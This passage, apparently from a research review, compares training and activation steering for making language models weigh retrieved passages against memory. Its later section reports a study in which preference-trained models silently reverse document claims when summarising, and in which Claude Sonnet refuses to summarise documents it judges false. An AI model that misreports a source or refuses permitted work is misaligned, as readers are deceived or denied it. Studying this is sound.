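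ParamMute works in other model families. Besides the extensions in the ParamMute paper, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* retested the method on three models, using part of ConFiQA to train every method that needed training. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the passage's answer, averaged across ConFiQA's three subsets. CANOE is a reinforcement-learning method that does not suppress any layers.

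| Model | Passage only | Context-DPO | CANOE | ParamMute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 | 37.6 | 86.1 | 85.1 |

ParamMute improved all three models considerably, but CANOE scored slightly higher on two of them and almost 10 points higher on Llama. Context-DPO barely changed Qwen's results, so not every training method is a reliable substitute. Even so, based on the retest, an operator has little reason to suppress layers if good training is available.

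### Replacing the fixed coefficient

Several of the same researchers have since moved away from a fixed λ. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, argue that fixed suppression ignores the input and may damage general abilities. Their method leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small control for every feed-forward layer, which sets that layer's strength at each token:

α = 2σ(wᵀh + b)

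Here h is the residual stream vector entering the layer, σ lies between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b. The layer's output is multiplied by α, which ranges from 0 to 2 and so can either weaken or strengthen memory. Training starts with α = 1 everywhere and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match a reference answer.

In an ablation directly relevant to ParamMute, the researchers trained a version in which each layer had a single strength for all inputs. On three sets of ordinary questions with passages, this raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, from 59.9 to 60.2 in Qwen3-1.7B and left it at 78.3 in Qwen3-8B. Letting the strength vary with the input raised the scores to 69.1 and 79.2. A fixed setting by itself therefore barely helped, which is consistent with the poor results of suppression without training. However, few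 of these questions may have involved a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

In this study, training the full weights lowered Qwen3-8B's average on ConFiQA from 22.3% to 10.7%, whereas SPARK raised it to 26.7%. The strong results for ordinary fine-tuning in the ParamMute paper may therefore depend on the training data. Training the full weights also lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for SPARK.

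Li, Huang and colleagues also separated questions where memory was right and the passage wrong from questions where the passage was right and memory wrong. This is a fairer test than CoFaithfulQA, because a model that copied every passage would fail on the first group. SPARK's average on each group matched or beat that of the strongest competing method. The two groups' activations were also further apart than in the unmodified model, at least from layer 15 onward in Qwen3-1.7B on one dataset. But the gain on ordinary questions was less than a point in the larger model, and the researchers have yet to test SPARK widely on the noisier results of real search systems.

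## Training models to weigh context against memory

SPARK leaves a model's weights frozen and trains a small control for each layer. Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE train the model itself to use good passages and resist bad ones, and the finished model needs no extra parts. Both favour true answers, whether they come from the passage or the model's memory, so they penalise both copying every passage and ignoring every passage.

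### Rewarding answers from memory

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer's reward R with the others:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. This fails when a false passage is so convincing that the model never gives the correct answer. For example, if the passage names London as the capital of France and the model writes "London" all 32 times, never "Paris", every answer earns a reward of 0. Every advantage is then also 0, so the model learns nothing.

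Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, get the missing answers by taking the passage away. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards an answer that exactly matches the reference answer. It handles each question as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers from the question alone, and training reinforces the correct ones.
2. The model writes 16 more answers with the passages in the prompt.
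3. Software takes the answers from step 1 and computes how likely the model would be to give them if it had seen the passages. It pools their rewards with those from step 2 and computes the advantages over the whole pool.

If the 16 answers with the passage are all "London" and the 16 without it are all "Paris", which is correct, the average reward in the pool is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. "Paris" gets an advantage of +1 and "London" gets −1, so training makes "Paris" more likely even when the passage is supplied. If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the signs reverse. Answers written with the passages also get a second advantage, computed within their own group, which makes the model lean towards the context when both sources are right.

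Because passages usually help, answers from memory would still lose most of these comparisons, and the model might stop using its memory. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply the negative advantages of memory-based answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which the software adjusts during training. In one run, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps, so wrong answers from memory carried almost no penalty.

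### What the model learned

The main tests used ConFiQA and counted the true answer as correct, whereas the ParamMute study counted the passage's false answer as correct. ConFiQA has three subtasks. QA questions need one fact, while MR and MC questions need a chain of facts. The false passages get one step of the chain wrong in MR and several wrong in MC. The training data contained equal numbers of correct and false passages.

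With false MR passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.5% of questions correctly when it was simply given the passages in its prompt, 26.9% after GRPO, and 43.9% after Knowledgeable-R1. Lin and colleagues then varied the number of misleading passages while keeping the question and right answer fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Misleading passages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
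| GRPO | 26.9 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.9 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 40.1 |

(The paper's caption names the MC subtask, but the first column matches its MR results.) A loss of 4 points from eight misleading passages is small, given that one repeated post changed the preferences of all the models Schuster and colleagues tested. However, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the model responds as the share of wrong passages changes, for example from one in five to four in five.

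A model could also score well on false passages by ignoring documents in general. To check for this, the researchers compared answers from Knowledgeable-R1 and GRPO on false passages from the MC subtask. Knowledgeable-R1's answers resembled the passages less (0.16 against 0.40 on a similarity score), and adding a passage changed its output probabilities less. Ignoring documents in general would produce the same two results, but it would also lower accuracy on correct passages, and Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy on those stayed within 2.5 points of GRPO's.

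Sorting the questions by which source was right gives better evidence. Here "memory" means the original model's answer without passages, and the last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Memory | Passages | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| right | wrong | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| wrong | right | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| wrong | wrong | 10.4 | 22.6 |

The model gained 33 points where only its memory was right and lost 3 where only the passages were right, as one would expect if it had learned to judge between them. The last row, where both were wrong, needs another explanation, since choosing between two wrong answers can't give a right one. Better recall is probably part of it. With no passages, accuracy on the false-passage MR questions rose from 25.9% to 36.7% after training. The model did better still with a partly false passage (43.9%), presumably because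 it used the true steps in the chain.

Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy on false MR passages depended heavily on how many of its training passages were false. With 1% false, it reached 17.3%, against 14.3% for GRPO. With 25% false it reached 29.3%, and with 50% it reached the 43.9% reported above. Lin and colleagues take the 1% result as proof that the model learns a decision boundary, but a 3-point gain is weak evidence for that. The accuracy on correct passages supports them better. If the model had only learned how often passages are false, more false passages in training should have made it distrust correct ones. Instead, its accuracy on those rose slightly, from 72.1% to 75.1%. The model therefore probably does learn to tell false passages from correct ones, but it needs many false examples to do so.

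The advantage over GRPO was smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested. It was still 9 points on false MR passages, but only 1.3 on MC and 1.6 on QA.

### Turning a debate into training data

TRACE, published in September 2026, uses a debate between models to find the wrong answers that training should suppress. It comes from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context: TRACE Fine-Tuning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a different paper from the one that introduced CK-PLUG, despite the similar title. They build the training data in four steps:

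1. The model that they want to train answers the question without passages.
2. It answers again with the passages. A stronger model, Qwen3-32B, criticises the answer and the reliability of the passages, and the first model revises. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, decides when to stop, after five rounds at most.
3. Software compares the answers with the reference and labels the question by which source supports the reference answer: memory, the passages or both. It discards questions that neither source supports.
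4. Each debate becomes one or more training records. A record contains a correct answer and often a wrong one that came up along the way.

For instance, the model might recall "Paris", switch to "London" after reading the passage, and return to "Paris" after criticism. The resulting record would hold "Paris" as the right answer, "London" as the wrong one, and a label showing that memory was the reliable source. Training then minimises, for each token of the two answers,

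−log p(right token) − λ log(1 − p(wrong token))

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the wrong answer. With natural logarithms and λ = 1, the second term is about 2.3 when the model gives "London" a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it gives "London" a probability of 0.1. SecAlign also trains on a wanted and an unwanted answer, though it compares the two directly.

Training of this kind made some models end their answers too soon. One wrote "Consor" where the answer was "Consort of the United Kingdom". TRACE therefore gives more weight to the later tokens of an answer and penalises the model for stopping before the answer is complete. The debate happens only while the researchers prepare the data, so the finished model answers alone and at normal speed.

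The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on ConFiQA for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Passages and subtask | No passages | Ordinary retrieval prompting | CK-PLUG | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, MR | 27.72 | 65.68 | 64.69 | 71.95 | 77.56 | 75.08 | 90.92 |
| Correct, MC | 24.66 | 66.39 | 66.55 | 77.70 | 77.36 | 75.51 | 91.05 |
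| Correct, QA | 31.67 | 74.35 | 78.66 | 74.70 | 80.03 | 80.90 | 86.91 |
| False, MR | 25.93 | 13.47 | 11.62 | 24.92 | 26.94 | 43.94 | 47.64 |
| False, MC | 25.82 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 21.05 | 19.74 | 37.34 | 39.04 |
| False, QA | 32.31 | 11.31 | 7.92 | 21.97 | 26.01 | 29.40 | 37.48 |

TRACE improved accuracy on both correct and false passages, which no fixed amount of steering has done. But more than half of its answers were still wrong when the passages were false, partly because the correct answer often wasn't in the model's memory.

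TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1 on false passages was 8.1 points on QA, 3.7 on MR and 1.7 on MC. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE was 5.2 points behind on MR and 0.3 ahead on QA. On HotpotQA, where useful passages are mixed with distractors, it trailed Knowledgeable-R1 by 2.2 points with Qwen and 5.9 with Llama. The small leads are also less certain because Huang, Sun and colleagues probably copied the other methods' figures from Lin and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods under their own conditions. All of these figures match the ones in that paper to the second decimal.

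A good part of TRACE's success comes from giving complete answers rather than from choosing a source. Its score averaged 65.5% over the six rows, but fell to 62.8% without the debate and to 61.4% without the pressure to give complete answers. Completeness matters so much because an answer must match the reference exactly. In one example, Knowledgeable-R1 answered "First Lady" and was marked wrong because the reference was "First Lady of the United States".

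Another example shows the behaviour that TRACE is meant to teach. The question asks for the native language of the head of government of Robert Evans's country. A false passage describes Evans as Belgian, which leads to the answer "Dutch", and Knowledgeable-R1 gave that answer. The TRACE model contradicted the passage, stating that Evans is a US citizen, and answered "English". But the same passage connects Belgium with Narendra Modi and describes Modi as a native speaker of Puerto Rican Spanish. A model could learn to reject text with such obvious errors and still accept a more plausible false passage. Both methods were trained and tested on passages from the same benchmark, so their ConFiQA results can't rule this out.

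### The argument that training will dominate

These results support the broader argument that training will be the usual way to get grounded answers, while editing activations will remain mostly a research tool. One technical reason is that a fixed steering vector acts the same way on useful passages and distractors, whereas a trained model's behaviour can depend on the whole input. Knowledgeable-R1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy over ordinary prompting by 4 to 18 points on correct passages and by 20 to 32 points on false ones. When Goyal and Daumé steered the same model, its accuracy rose on one kind of passage and fell on the other, though the two studies used different questions.

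Training can also teach a model to use information that software adds to the prompt, such as the address of the page a passage came from. Without such a label, neither the model nor a probe can tell a genuine passage from an identical forgery.

The rest of the argument for training is practical. A trained model runs on ordinary serving software, while steering needs code that changes activations at particular layers. Developers already train every release, so they can add false and irrelevant passages to the training data. Customers of a closed model benefit from any training the provider has done, but they can't edit the model's activations. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own steering method in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*

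### Prompting and training against steering

The best-known evidence that steering performs worse comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. They did this for 500 concepts in each setting. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the request (r) and read fluently (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

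score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer that fails completely on any one of these scores 0.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small set of trained added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
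| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 |

Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion one, while the score for difference in means stayed about the same. Simple directions were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it, and difference in means identified texts containing the concept slightly more accurately than prompting did.

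AxBench is only indirect evidence about grounding, because mentioning a bridge in every answer is a different task from deciding whether to believe a passage. The table also complicates the contrast between training and steering. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it works by changing activations and so needs special serving code.

Newer studies have narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose sparse-autoencoder features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned each feature's strength separately. On several sets of topics, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

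Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that an instruction in the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate this uneven pattern, and its best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, also let the strength depend on the input. Their method, CLAS, replaces the residual stream vector h with

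h′ = h + (cᵀh + b) d

where d is a fixed direction and training learns c and b for each layer. Setting c to zero gives ordinary steering. They compared the methods on tasks such as translating or reasoning step by step without an instruction to do so. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on ten tasks.

| Model | Fixed steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
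| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

This comparison somewhat favours CLAS. All the methods learned from ten example answers per task, which is too few to show what fine-tuning can do. The steering methods also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find their directions. For Qwen, a prompt that only described the task averaged about 87%, the same as CLAS.

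Still, CLAS and SPARK partly answer the technical argument, because a learned edit can depend on the input in a way that a fixed edit can't. They also make the two approaches harder to separate, since they learn from examples by the same kind of optimisation as fine-tuning. They differ from fine-tuning in that they leave the original weights unchanged.

None of these comparisons involves a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by testing whether models can judge an argument by its logic rather than by how plausible its conclusion sounds. On English problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning, while Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3 and 98.8. Across other languages, fine-tuning ranged from about 1 point behind steering to 5 points ahead.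 Strong steering also sharply reduced performance on factual questions. If grounding behaves similarly, good steering might come within a few points of fine-tuning on the target task but still have worse side effects.

### What steering still offers

Steering used to have a clear advantage over fine-tuning in the computing power it needed. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, who developed FaithfulRAG, objected that fine-tuning for faithfulness takes substantial computing power and is hard to transfer to other models. The first objection has weakened, since one pass through the data with Knowledgeable-R1 took 98 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, and TRACE trained a small adapter on consumer graphics cards. CLAS needed even less computation, with one to four minutes of tuning per task once it had a direction. But steering is also hard to transfer, since Minder and colleagues had to find a new direction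 for each model family.

Reversibility matters more, because fine-tuning can damage abilities that an operator would want back. Heyman and Vandeputte note that fine-tuning for one purpose can override safety behaviour a model learned earlier. An operator can switch steering off, or remove an adapter that is still separate from the model's weights. But input-dependent steering can do as much damage as fine-tuning while it is on. When Hsu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-70B to refuse toxic requests, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 88 points with CLAS, an input-dependent method, 34 with LoRA and 6 with fixed steering.

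Steering's most distinctive advantage is that it can be adjusted at run time, since a faithful summary and a factual answer call for different levels of reliance on the context. Lou and colleagues found a single direction in each of four models that moves answers smoothly towards memory or the context as its strength changes. Knowledgeable-R1 has a comparable setting, but changing it requires retraining the model. Doubling the weight of its context-based objective raised accuracy on correct MC passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered it on false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%.

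A trained model could instead choose between the document and its memory based on the prompt, as models already do when a user asks for a summary. This would require training on different kinds of requests, but Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE trained only on questions with one true answer. Neither paper tests whether the resulting model would still accurately report that a passage names London as the capital of France.

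### How far trained resistance extends

Training a model to resist false passages may not help it with kinds of conflict that were absent from the training data. Lin and colleagues trained and tested Knowledgeable-R1 on the same ConFiQA subtasks. They also trained it on HotpotQA and tested it on two other sets of multi-fact questions. On one set, it beat GRPO by about 4 points in both Qwen and Llama. On the other, MuSiQue, it was 0.3 points ahead in Qwen and 1.9 behind in Llama. Its ability to handle distractors carried over to some extent, but the researchers did not train it on one kind of false passage and test it on another, nor did they test it on passages that an attacker had written to defeat the training.

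Lou and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether steering transfers between datasets. They found a steering direction using the single-name substitutions in NQ-Swap, then applied it to other datasets without refitting. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards memory raised the share of memorized answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, which includes whole false paragraphs, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, a set of false statements.

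Steering towards the context raised scores on more realistic tasks. On RGB, a retrieval benchmark, Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. But the RGB passages were deliberately false and the model succeeded by following them, so the result has the same ambiguity as ParamMute's on ConFiQA. On CRAG, whose retrieved pages can be outdated or only partly relevant, scores rose by just 1 to 2.5 points in the four models. Steering also reduced accuracy on questions that the models had answered perfectly without a conflicting passage. Accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.7% when steering towards the context, and to between 80.8% and 98.0% when steering towards memory.

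Lou and colleagues compared their steering direction with eight other steering and decoding methods, but not with a trained model. Lin and colleagues compared Knowledgeable-R1 with CK-PLUG, which adjusts output probabilities, but not with a method that edits activations. A fair test would train and steer the same model on the same mixture of correct, false and irrelevant passages, then evaluate both methods on kinds of conflict absent from that mixture. Russinovich's comparison of CounterSteer and SecAlign comes close to this for injected instructions, as do the ParamMute studies for documents that are always correct. There seems to be no such comparison for mixed documents.

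### Better results and wider use

The evidence therefore only partly settles whether training works better than steering. Training clearly beats fixed steering for adding concepts, and Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE improved results on both good and bad passages, which fixed steering hasn't done. When examples are scarce, the evidence suggests a smaller gap between training and steering whose strength depends on the input, and there is little evidence comparing the two for grounding.

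The prediction that training will be more widely used is safer, because it depends less on test scores. Even if steering worked equally well, customers of closed models could not apply it themselves, and developers would find it easier to add examples to their training data than to maintain code that edits activations. A provider could build steering into its service and let customers set the strength, but training the model to follow instructions about which source to use could achieve much of the same effect. Steering is most likely to be adopted by operators who run open-weight models and can't retrain them, for example because a regulator has approved a particular set of weights.

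Wider use of training would not by itself make answers dependable. Developers choose the rewards, and some alignment training makes models less faithful to their sources. A bank or hospital that relies on a closed model usually can't inspect the mixture of passages used in training. In Lin and colleagues' tests, accuracy on false passages was 17% with one mixture and 44% with another.

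## Alignment training that makes models misreport their sources

Researchers designed Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE to change how a model weighs documents against its memory. Ordinary training for helpfulness and safety can shift the same balance by accident. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to summarize a document often change a claim that contradicts what they learned in training, and that one stage of training made this much more common.

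They studied summaries because a summary has only one job, which is to report the source, including its errors.

### One document with two possible claims

The FaithConflict dataset contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in a pair differ only in their claim, which a shared template, about 264 words long on average, presents as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the confirming document's claim is that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, which agrees with what models learn in training. The opposing document's claim is that infants sleep most deeply and safely on their stomachs.

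Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence, and a second model labelled the result. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note that the claim may be wrong. Weakening "confirmed" to "claims", inserting a word such as "falsely", adding a correction, treating the document as fiction and refusing all counted as unfaithful. So did silent reversal, in which the summary reports the opposite of the document's claim and gives no sign of the change. The main measure is

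FaithGap = faithful share on confirming documents − faithful share on opposing documents

Llama-3.1-70B summarized 95.7% of the confirming documents faithfully and 69.6% of the opposing ones, a gap of 26.1 percentage points. Every model scored at least 94.5% on the confirming documents, so the gap doesn't come from an inability to summarize.

The gap averaged 30.7 points for claims on safety topics (health and scientific misinformation, and stereotypes about social groups), 16.8 for plain facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested questions such as whether the multiverse is proper science. Models therefore seem to change a claim mainly when they have learned a definite answer that contradicts it.

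### Larger gaps in larger models

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight families. The gaps ranged from 3.8 points, in a version of Tulu-3 8B trained without safety data, to 32.3 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all five open-weight families, the larger finished model had the larger gap. In Llama-3.1, for example, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

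The paper calls this a reverse scaling law, which is a strong term for two sizes per family. Size alone also doesn't seem to explain the gap. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the gap was 6.3 points in Tulu-3 8B and 4.2 in Tulu-3 70B. DeepSeek-V3, far larger than the other open-weight models, had a gap of 15.8.

Asking a model to reason before summarizing widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, most of all in Llama-3.1-70B, where it reached 40.7 points. It narrowed the gap in the preference-trained versions of Tulu-3. The gap hardly changed in Claude, but only because faithfulness fell on both kinds of document, to 10.3% on the opposing ones and 42.4% on the confirming ones. Claude usually reasoned that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. This suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had invented the studies, but Claude had been asked to summarize the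 document.

The effect also appears outside summaries. When models were asked what the study concluded and told to report only what the document stated, the gap on safety topics averaged 30.6 points across the 19 open-weight checkpoints. Retrieval systems use a similar question format.

### The jump at preference training

Developers usually train a base model further in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training (DPO) comes next, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to math problems. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate checkpoints of its Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 models, so outsiders can measure the gap after each stage.

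| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The way Tulu-3 70B failed is more worrying than how often it failed. On opposing documents about safety topics, its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3% at the DPO stage, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A parent could give the model an article recommending that infants sleep on their stomachs and get a summary in which the article recommends sleeping on their backs. The parent would get sound advice but wrongly believe that it came from the article.

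Before DPO, only 2.3% of the summaries on safety topics were hedged and none carried a disclaimer, and silent reversal was already the most common failure. There was therefore little to remove, so the figures don't quite support Zahraei and colleagues' claim that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made such changes visible.

The 46.9% also depends on the prompt, which began with "You are a helpful assistant". Without that line, silent reversals still rose from 3.9% to 27.2%. DPO affected OLMo-3 less. Over all topics, it raised silent reversals from 4.6% to 11.3% in OLMo-3 32B, compared with 2.8% to 23.9% in Tulu-3 70B.

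### What in the training data is responsible

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the misreporting arises because preference data penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims. If graders who want harmless answers reject a summary that repeats a dangerous falsehood, DPO makes such summaries less likely, and the model may also become less likely to report harmless errors faithfully.

One experiment tested the role of safety data by training Llama-3.1-8B twice with the Tulu-3 recipe, once with all the data and once without the examples another model had labelled as safety-related. The table gives the FaithGap in points.

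| Training | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

The paper concludes that safety training is a primary driver of the problem on safety topics, but removing the safety data closed less than a fifth of the gap on those topics (7.5 of 40.4 points), and DPO more than doubled the gap even without that data. Removing the data also lowered the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. With all the data, DPO widened the gap while lowering the safety score from 88.2 to 80.1, so a wider gap doesn't simply result from making the model safer.

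A more direct test used Tulu-3's reward model, which predicts which of two answers graders would prefer. The researchers gave it a faithful and an unfaithful response to each opposing document, both built from templates. If the proposed cause fully explained the misreporting, the reward model should favour unfaithful responses most on the topics where the trained model misreports most. The table compares the reward model's preferences with the behaviour of Tulu-3 70B after DPO, with the paper's ten categories merged into five.

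| Topic | Reward model prefers the faithful response, % | Faithful summaries after DPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 86 | 33 |
| Health and science misinformation | 59 | 46 |
| Factual errors | 23 | 56 |
| Mathematics | 93 | 81 |
| Contested questions | 97 | 94 |

The two columns don't match well. The reward model scored faithful summaries of stereotypes clearly higher than unfaithful ones, yet the trained model misreported stereotypes most. The reward model scored unfaithful responses higher only for plain factual errors. Results also changed with the kind of response. When the researchers used summaries written by models, the reward model scored the unfaithful ones slightly higher on safety topics, though the difference was not significant.

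A general habit of correcting errors might explain more of the pattern than safety training does. Graders usually prefer true answers, and a model that learns to give them may do so even when the task is to report someone else's mistake. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* found a similar drawback in methods meant to make models more truthful. But nobody has tested this explanation here, and Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from that of the training data. That would require training matched models on the same data with different algorithms.

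### How far prompts and retraining helped

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states, without adding its own knowledge or judgment. Across 15 models, this raised the share of faithful reports on opposing documents by a median of 8.8 points, though four models got worse. GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1%, which nearly closed its gap, but Claude Sonnet reached only 75.5%.

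Gemma-3 12B had the largest drop in its share of faithful answers, because it had often reported the claim and then added a separate warning. The instruction ruled out the warning, and on social topics the share fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An operator who wants an accurate report and an honest warning should therefore ask for both.

In Tulu-3 70B after DPO, the instruction partly replaced silent reversals with hedged summaries. On safety topics, in runs without the "helpful assistant" line, reversals fell from 27.2% to 10.9%, but hedged summaries rose from 8.8% to 27.2%. This is still an improvement, because a reader can notice a hedge.

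The researchers also tried corrective training. They started from Tulu-3 8B as it was before DPO and ran DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, about half the released DPO model's 21.6. However, the checkpoint they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same prompt, and it summarized slightly more of the opposing documents faithfully (88.4%, against 86.7% after corrective training). The improvement may therefore come mostly from leaving out the original preference data. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model was still safe and capable.

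### When a model should not just repeat the claim

One objection is that a model should sometimes decline to repeat a dangerous falsehood. A summary that states without comment that infants should sleep on their stomachs could lead to a death if a parent reads nothing else.

Zahraei and colleagues accept part of this. They limit their argument to requests for a report of what a source claims, and agree that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do. Their scoring also allows a model to report the claim and add an open disclaimer in the same answer. They object to a model silently changing the claim, because the reader then can't judge the source.

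The FaithGap counts a refusal and a silent reversal as equally unfaithful. The table shows, in percent, how four models responded to opposing documents on safety topics.

| Model | Faithful | Silent reversal | Refusal | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B before DPO | 90.9 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 36.3 | 46.9 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 46.6 | 10.1 |

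Claude had the largest overall gap, mostly because it refused openly. A refusal is unhelpful to a moderator who needs to know what a post claims, but it doesn't deceive anyone. On this evidence, Tulu-3 is the more dangerous summarizer, although its gap is slightly smaller.

An open disclaimer helps only if the reader notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct a user's false statement, they often mix agreement with disagreement, which obscures the correction. Putting the disclaimer in a separate sentence, as the FaithConflict rules require, should reduce that problem.

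The labels deserve some caution too, because a single model, Qwen-2.5 32B, assigned all of them, and Sun and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge can be biased by its own memory. As a check, five people labelled 100 outputs. They agreed closely on whether a summary was faithful (a kappa of 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority verdict matched the judge's in all 100 cases. But those outputs all came from one model, so the check gives little evidence about the labels on other models' outputs.

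A larger concern is that the judge was told to count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful. A grounded answer should attribute its claims to their source, so some of the measured failures are probably good summaries. This concern applies much less to silent reversals.

Silent reversals may also be rare outside the laboratory. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of each model's summaries counted as unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those written after reasoning, silently reversed the claim. Reasoning first made all seven models more faithful, whereas on FaithConflict it usually makes models less faithful. The posts were short and informal, but the FaithConflict documents imitate authoritative research, so the risk of silent reversal is probably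 greatest when a false claim appears in an official-looking report.

### Other ways training shifts the balance

Training data can also change how much a model relies on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few answers in three instruction datasets depended on such text. Its hypothesis is that models trained on such data learn to give the user's text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on many answers already stored in its memory made it rely more on that memory.

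Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, looked for this kind of shift inside three small models, comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version. After one false sentence, base Llama-3.2-3B gave the false answer 67.5% of the time, and the tuned version did so 26.3% of the time. After a false paragraph, the rates were 98.3% and 95.4%. Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern. The prompts were plain text to complete, without a chat format. This may be why the tuned models resisted a single false sentence, while the chat models in Jeripity Venkata's study nearly always accepted one.

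Tuning seemed to change how strongly attention heads acted more than it changed which heads mattered. Of the ten heads with the most influence on the choice between context and memory, eight to ten were the same before and after tuning. Suppressing the five strongest context heads made every version follow the context less, by 31 to 83 points in the base models and 10 to 34 in the tuned ones. A developer could in principle track those heads during training and notice when the balance between context and memory shifts.

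### Internal measurements as a check on training

Both steering and training start from a default balance that earlier training set, sometimes unintentionally. An operator who adds a steering direction may be compensating for a shift the developer never noticed. Methods that work poorly as controls could still help find such shifts, because a measurement can be informative without changing the model's behaviour.

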